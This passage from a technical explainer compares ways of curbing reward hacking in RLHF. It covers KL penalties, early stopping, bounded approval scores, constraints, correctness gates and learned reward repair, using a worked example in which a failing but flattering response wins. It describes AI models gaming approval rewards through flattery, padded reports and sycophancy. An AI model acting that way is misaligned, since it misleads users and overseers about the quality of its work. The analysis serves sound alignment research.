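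The instruction tests are limited as evidence about human feedback because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and judged the results. The tests therefore could not expose any bias in its preferences. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour regions that are flat but wrong. Flattery could be one of them, since there are many similar ways to flatter someone and people may like them all. The method seems better suited to preventing surplus brackets than flattery.

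Ackermann and colleagues found a related benefit from reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. By the formula for π*, each reset allows another multiplication by exp(R/β), so two rounds at β = 0.05 would raise the flattery from 0.1% to 99.4%. In practice, resets raised one summarisation model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the KL penalty instead did not match this. They attribute the difference to training long enough between resets to settle in flatter regions. Another of the four models they tested did slightly worse with resets.

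### Stopping early

The simplest way to keep a policy near its starting point is to stop training sooner, either after a set number of steps or when the KL divergence reaches a limit. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a given divergence. The penalty can produce a higher proxy reward at the same divergence, but not a higher true reward.

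Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty can sometimes improve on early stopping alone. They stopped their instruction-following runs early based on win rates during training, but the 3B model still did better with a KL penalty than without one, and better still with the gradient penalty.

A single stopping point may also suit some tasks better than others. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder maths without a penalty, its accuracy in the most difficult categories rose from 11.7% to 15.2% by step 250, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest categories, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0%, then to 87.9%. Stopping at step 250 would have kept the gains on difficult problems but left accuracy on easy ones about one percentage point lower. With the gradient penalty, the model trained for all 1,000 steps and reached 16.2% in the most difficult categories and 89.2%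 in the easiest.

With a combined reward, stopping early limits how much the agent learns from both terms. If pleasing users is easier than fixing bugs, the agent may already flatter users by the time training stops, while its code has barely improved. DeepSeek's researchers instead added preference rewards near the end of training, so only the training on those rewards was shortened.

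## Limits, constraints and corrections on the feedback term

A KL penalty restrains the policy without changing the combined reward. Designers can also change how approval enters the reward, so that an exploit yields less. The three responses from the discussion of weights show why this matters. A completes the task but receives little approval (task reward 1, H = 0.2). B gives up some task reward for more approval (task reward 0.7, H = 0.8). C fails the task but has H = 5. If task reward and weighted approval are simply added, B never scores highest, whatever the feedback weight λ.

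### Bounded approval scores

C can win because a reward model's scores have no upper limit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace H with

u = log σ(H − H_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

H_ref is the score of a response that is just good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(H − H_ref) is the predicted probability that people would prefer the new response to that reference. The logarithm of this probability never rises above zero, so a response that already clearly beats the reference has almost nothing more to gain. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) uses the probability itself, which lies between 0 and 1, and calls the method Preference as Reward (PAR).

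With λ = 1.5 and H_ref = 0, the combined rewards are:

| Response | Plain H | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | 0.10 | **1.82** |
| B | 1.90 | **0.14** | 1.73 |
| C | **7.50** | −0.01 | 1.49 |

The winner is different under each formula. However, the same λ gives approval a different weight in each column, so designers who change the formula have to choose λ again. B wins with the log-sigmoid when λ is between 1.32 and 1.92, but with the sigmoid only when λ is between 2.14 and 2.31. Above those ranges, C wins again.

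The formulas also handle low scores differently. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives an honest answer −8. The log-sigmoid keeps almost the whole penalty, so at λ = 1.5 the answer loses 12 points, far more than the task reward could make up. With PAR, the feedback term is at most λ, so if λ is no more than 1, a complete failure can't outscore a complete success.

The argument for the logarithm rests on the KL formula, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(u/β). When β is 1, that factor is the chance that people would prefer the response to the reference. Raising this chance from 99% to 99.9% makes a response about 1% more likely, whereas raw scores would make it ten times more likely. Adding two transformed scores multiplies two such chances, so the sum favours responses that are good in both respects, provided the two judgements are independent.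 Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response with a 90% chance on each of two qualities with one that has 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to the same total for both, but the transformed sum gives the balanced response a factor 1.8 times as large. A pass or fail from a test suite isn't a score of this kind, so the argument doesn't directly apply to a coding assistant.

The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness. At every level of KL divergence, models trained on transformed rewards beat the starting model more often than those trained on raw rewards, according to two judges not used in training. They also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to see a professional.

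The transform's effect depends heavily on the reference score. For helpfulness, the team used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. When they used zero for every prompt instead, the results were worse than with raw scores. Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, so zero may be easy to exceed on one prompt and unreachable on another. If the reference score is too low, the reward levels off before the model has learned much, and if it is too high, the transform does almost nothing.

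Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other remedies on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model with the starting model, adjusting for length:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| ODIN's quality score | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
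| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented a complete collapse but left the model slightly worse than it started, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The two studies used different models, data and KL penalties, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Clipping bounds the reward but still failed, perhaps because its limits follow the running average and rose along with the hacked scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 did help in a separate test. ODIN is meant to separate length from quality, but its answers were about four times as long as the starting model's.

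In further tests, three of four models deteriorated when Fu and colleagues trained them on raw scores, and PAR kept all three stable. Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons and preferred the PAR-trained model in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. But PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of each run. Its main benefit is keeping the model good for longer, so choosing exactly when to stop training matters less.

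PAR also helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because PAR steadies the critic, a network that predicts future reward, and GRPO has no critic. Another reason may be that, in groups with equal task rewards, GRPO's normalisation undoes the sigmoid's compression of high scores.

No increasing transform changes which response has the higher H, so a padded bug-fix report still beats a plain one, only by less.

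### Requiring a minimum of approval

Instead of paying for approval at a fixed rate, designers can require a certain amount of it:

maximise E[R_task] subject to E[H] ≥ θ

The usual way to solve this is with a Lagrangian:

L = E[R_task] + μ(E[H] − θ), with μ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multiplier μ to lower it. With a step size η, the update is

μ ← max(0, μ + η(θ − E[H]))

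The multiplier has the same role as λ, but it rises while approval is below the threshold θ and falls once approval exceeds it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a well-known use, Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness score while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a limit.

Because the constraint applies to average approval, the agent can do better than always giving B, which has the highest task reward (0.7) of the responses that meet the threshold of θ = 0.5. If it gives A 93.75% of the time and C 6.25% of the time, average approval is exactly 0.5 and average task reward is 0.94. One request in sixteen then gets a useless response that serves only to raise the average approval.

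Capping H at 1 closes this loophole, because C no longer supplies enough approval to be worth its cost. The result then depends on the threshold:

| Threshold θ | Best policy with H capped at 1 | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Half A, half B | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | Always B | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | Half B, half C | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | Always C | 0 |

A threshold only slightly above what good work can earn therefore brings the original problem back, even with a cap.

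The multiplier can also overshoot. With no cap and η = 0.1, μ rises by 0.03 per update while the agent always gives A. After seven updates μ is 0.21 and C becomes the best response. If the agent then switches entirely to C, average approval jumps to 5 and μ falls back to zero. Average approval over the eight rounds meets the threshold, but in any one round the agent gives only A or only C. Real training changes a policy more gradually, so the swings should be milder.

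*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes a similar objection, that Lagrangian methods guarantee the constraint only for an average of the policies seen in training, and developers can't average a large model's parameters in this way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) looks for guarantees about the last policy instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that switches on only when the average cost exceeds its limit. Designers could adapt the idea to approval and apply it to each response:

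R_task − k · max(0, 0.5 − H)

A then scores 1 − 0.3k, B scores 0.7 and C scores 0. B wins whenever the penalty strength k is above 1, and C never wins, because approval beyond 0.5 adds nothing to the score. This form seems better when a few responses can have wildly inflated scores. It still depends on the reward model correctly identifying which responses reach 0.5.

Constraints can work as intended on the scores they control. In a small experiment in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), a policy chose between two candidate responses to each prompt. It had to maximise a learned safety score while keeping the average helpfulness score at or above −0.647. On new prompts, helpfulness averaged −0.629, which met the requirement. That score alone does not establish whether people would have found the responses more helpful.

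### Finding the useful range of two rewards

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use constraints specifically to counter over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They used the average of several other measures of the text's quality and variety as the true reward.

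Training on either reward alone raised the true reward until a turning point, called the proxy point, after which the true reward fell. A surface fitted to the results from all the runs was used to estimate which pair of scores would give the highest true reward. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points, and using it as the thresholds gave better results. A level of approval that is safe when approval is the only reward may therefore be too high, or needlessly low, once a task reward is added.

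The main objective in their best method was to stay close to the original model, while both rewards had to hit their thresholds exactly. The multipliers could range from −1 to 1, so a reward that overshot its threshold began to count against the policy. At a multiplier of −0.1, A, B and C would score 0.98, 0.62 and −0.5. This method outperformed a weighted sum with tuned weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. A version with only minimum thresholds did almost as well, but the intent score kept rising past its useful range.

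Setting the thresholds 10% too low made the model improve faster at first but level off at a lower true reward. When they were 10% too high, training put too little weight on staying close to the original model, and the model over-optimised both rewards. Designers could easily make a 10% error if they had to estimate the proxy point from a few hundred human ratings.

Finding the thresholds took ten training runs, the same number the researchers allowed for tuning the fixed weights. They also tried a search that adjusted the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. This search did well, but the range of workable thresholds was small, which may have made it easier. Every version needs some access to the true reward. Neither reward measured human approval, so the experiment is better evidence for the general method than for any particular setting for H.

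*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that the function used to keep multipliers between −1 and 1 made them react slowly, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met a constraint. Clipping the multipliers to the same range worked better.

### Gates

A gate makes the task result decide which responses can compete, and approval then ranks them. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, developed a version at Meta called HERO, for maths problems. A program first checks whether each answer in a group is correct. The reward model's scores are then rescaled separately among the wrong answers and the right ones:

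wrong answers: −α + 2α · s

right answers: (1 − β) + 2β · s

Here s is 0 for the lowest reward-model score among answers with the same verdict and 1 for the highest. With α = β = 0.1, wrong answers get rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and right ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so a wrong answer is never rewarded more than a right one, whatever its reward-model score.

The outcome for the three responses depends on where the designers set the pass mark. A response that is alone in its category gets the lowest value in its range.

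| Pass mark for the task reward | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | A, C, B |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | B, A, C |

C can't win in either case. But the strict pass mark treats B's partial success as a failure and ranks it below C.

Tao and colleagues compared HERO with a plain weighted mixture of the correctness check and the reward model. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check.

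| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, weight of 0.1 on the check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Mixture, weight of 0.5 on the check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Mixture, weight of 0.9 on the check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The check alone scored 58.3 on the easy-to-check tests, and the best mixture hardly improved on it. The last column may cover only one of the two hard-to-check tests, because HERO's 73.2 matches its result on that test, while its average over both was 66.3. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without this weighting it scored 60.8 and 69.4, still ahead of every mixture.

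Training on problems with hard-to-check answers showed the danger of using the reward model alone. The reward model's average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to practically zero.

That reward model scored mathematical quality, and approval may behave differently behind the same gate. Most of HERO's gain came from ranking wrong answers, which raised the hard-to-check score from 62.2 to 68.4 when added to the check. In maths, a nearly correct solution is a useful step towards a correct one, but the failed bug fix with the highest approval may just have the most reassuring report. When every response in a group fails, GRPO's normalisation also cancels the effect of the narrow range, so training strongly reinforces C. With human feedback, it would be safer to set α to zero, so that approval ranks only the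 responses that pass.

A gate is also limited by the accuracy of its check. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the best program Tao and colleagues tested accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68.4% of the correct ones. A gate that relied on this program would limit the remaining correct answers to the rewards given to failures, however good they were.

Han and colleagues proposed, but did not test, another gate that rewards hearts only when helpfulness is high. If H counted only for responses with a task reward of at least 0.5, A would score 1 + 0.2λ, B 0.7 + 0.8λ and C 0. B would win whenever λ exceeded 0.5, and C would never win. To use such a gate, Meta would have to score each response for both helpfulness and hearts instead of giving each reward model its own prompts. The gate would also depend on a learned helpfulness model, which a policy could learn to exploit.

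### Limiting how long approval counts

Designers can also keep the formula and train for fewer steps. Suppose C starts 1,000 times less likely than A, and every 100 steps at λ = 0.3 multiply the odds of C over A by e, or about 2.7. After 400 steps, the agent still gives A about 18 times as often as C. After 1,700 steps, it gives C about 24,000 times as often as A. The combined reward ranks C above A throughout, but a short run ends before the agent comes to favor C.

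The last stage of *DeepSeek-R1*'s training used preference rewards only in a short phase at the end. The researchers kept this phase short because they had seen the policy hack their helpfulness reward model. The policy's reward score kept rising while its performance on competitive programming problems fell.

That reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, so it predicted a model's judgement of what people would find helpful. The team had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, kept only clear preferences, and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. These steps should have reduced noise and some of the bias towards length, but not DeepSeek-V3's other biases.

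Over the whole last stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its rating on competitive programming problems rose from 1,746 to 2,029, so the short preference phase did not visibly damage reasoning. The AlpacaEval gain is weaker evidence of real helpfulness, because language models judge such tests too. DeepSeek's results also don't show whether 200 or 800 steps would have been better. A product that retrains on user feedback every few hours can't rely on this limit on steps unless it restarts from an earlier model or removes the feedback term for long periods.

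### Feedback as a correction

So far the task reward has been the safeguard and approval the risk. It can be the other way round. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a faulty reward that a person wrote by hand and use human preferences to repair it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains on

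r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g is a learned correction, initially zero, for taking action a in state s and reaching s′. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an older system, and the program fits g to all the comparisons so far.

Many corrections could explain the same comparisons, so the fitting process includes two further terms. One term keeps g close to zero where the written reward agrees with the person. The other applies where they disagree and keeps g close to zero for the behaviour the person preferred, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the worse behaviour. This suits written rewards that are too high for some behaviour, which the researchers say is true of most known cases of reward hacking. Both terms fade over the rounds in case that assumption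 is wrong.

Suppose the written reward is the plain sum at λ = 0.3, so the rewards are 1.06 for A, 0.94 for B and 1.5 for C. The agent learns to give C, but the reference policy gives A, and reviewers prefer A. A correction of −2.64 lowers C's reward to −1.14 and raises the predicted chance that reviewers prefer A to C to 90%. The rewards for A and B don't change, so the order becomes A, B, C. If reviewers also preferred B to A, the program would lower A's reward as well.

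The reference policy provides a contrast that exposes the exploit. It doesn't have to be good, because the agent isn't penalised for moving away from it. On standard reward-hacking benchmarks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a whole reward from preferences, and needed far fewer comparisons. Correcting a few bad steps is easier than learning everything people want. Dynalize also subtracts penalties as exploits appear, but it uses a language model to write the penalties.

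The preferences in these experiments came from a formula based on the true reward, with random errors but no systematic bias. Real reviewers might like C, in which case the program would count the comparison as one where the written reward was right, and the term that keeps g close to zero would help preserve the exploit. Human feedback can repair a reward only where people recognise the bad behaviour, so this approach suits visible failures, such as a blocked motorway ramp, better than flattery.

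### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it prevents | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | Large gains from very high scores | A good reference score for each prompt | Large penalties for underrated answers |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | Large gains or losses from extreme scores | A reference score and a newly chosen λ | Exploits that cost no task reward |
| Constraint on average approval | Pursuit of approval far beyond the threshold | A threshold based on the true reward | Rare, overrated failures that raise the average |
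| Penalty for each response below a threshold | Any gain from approval above the threshold | Scores that are reliable near the threshold | Responses that reach the threshold by deception |
| Gate | Approved failures outranking successes | An accurate check and a sensible pass mark | Exploits among responses with the same verdict |
| Late, short use of approval | Gradual build-up of exploits | A stopping point chosen in advance | Exploits that the agent learns quickly |
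| Learned correction | Exploits of a hand-written reward | Reviewers who recognise the bad behaviour | Biases that reviewers share with the reward |
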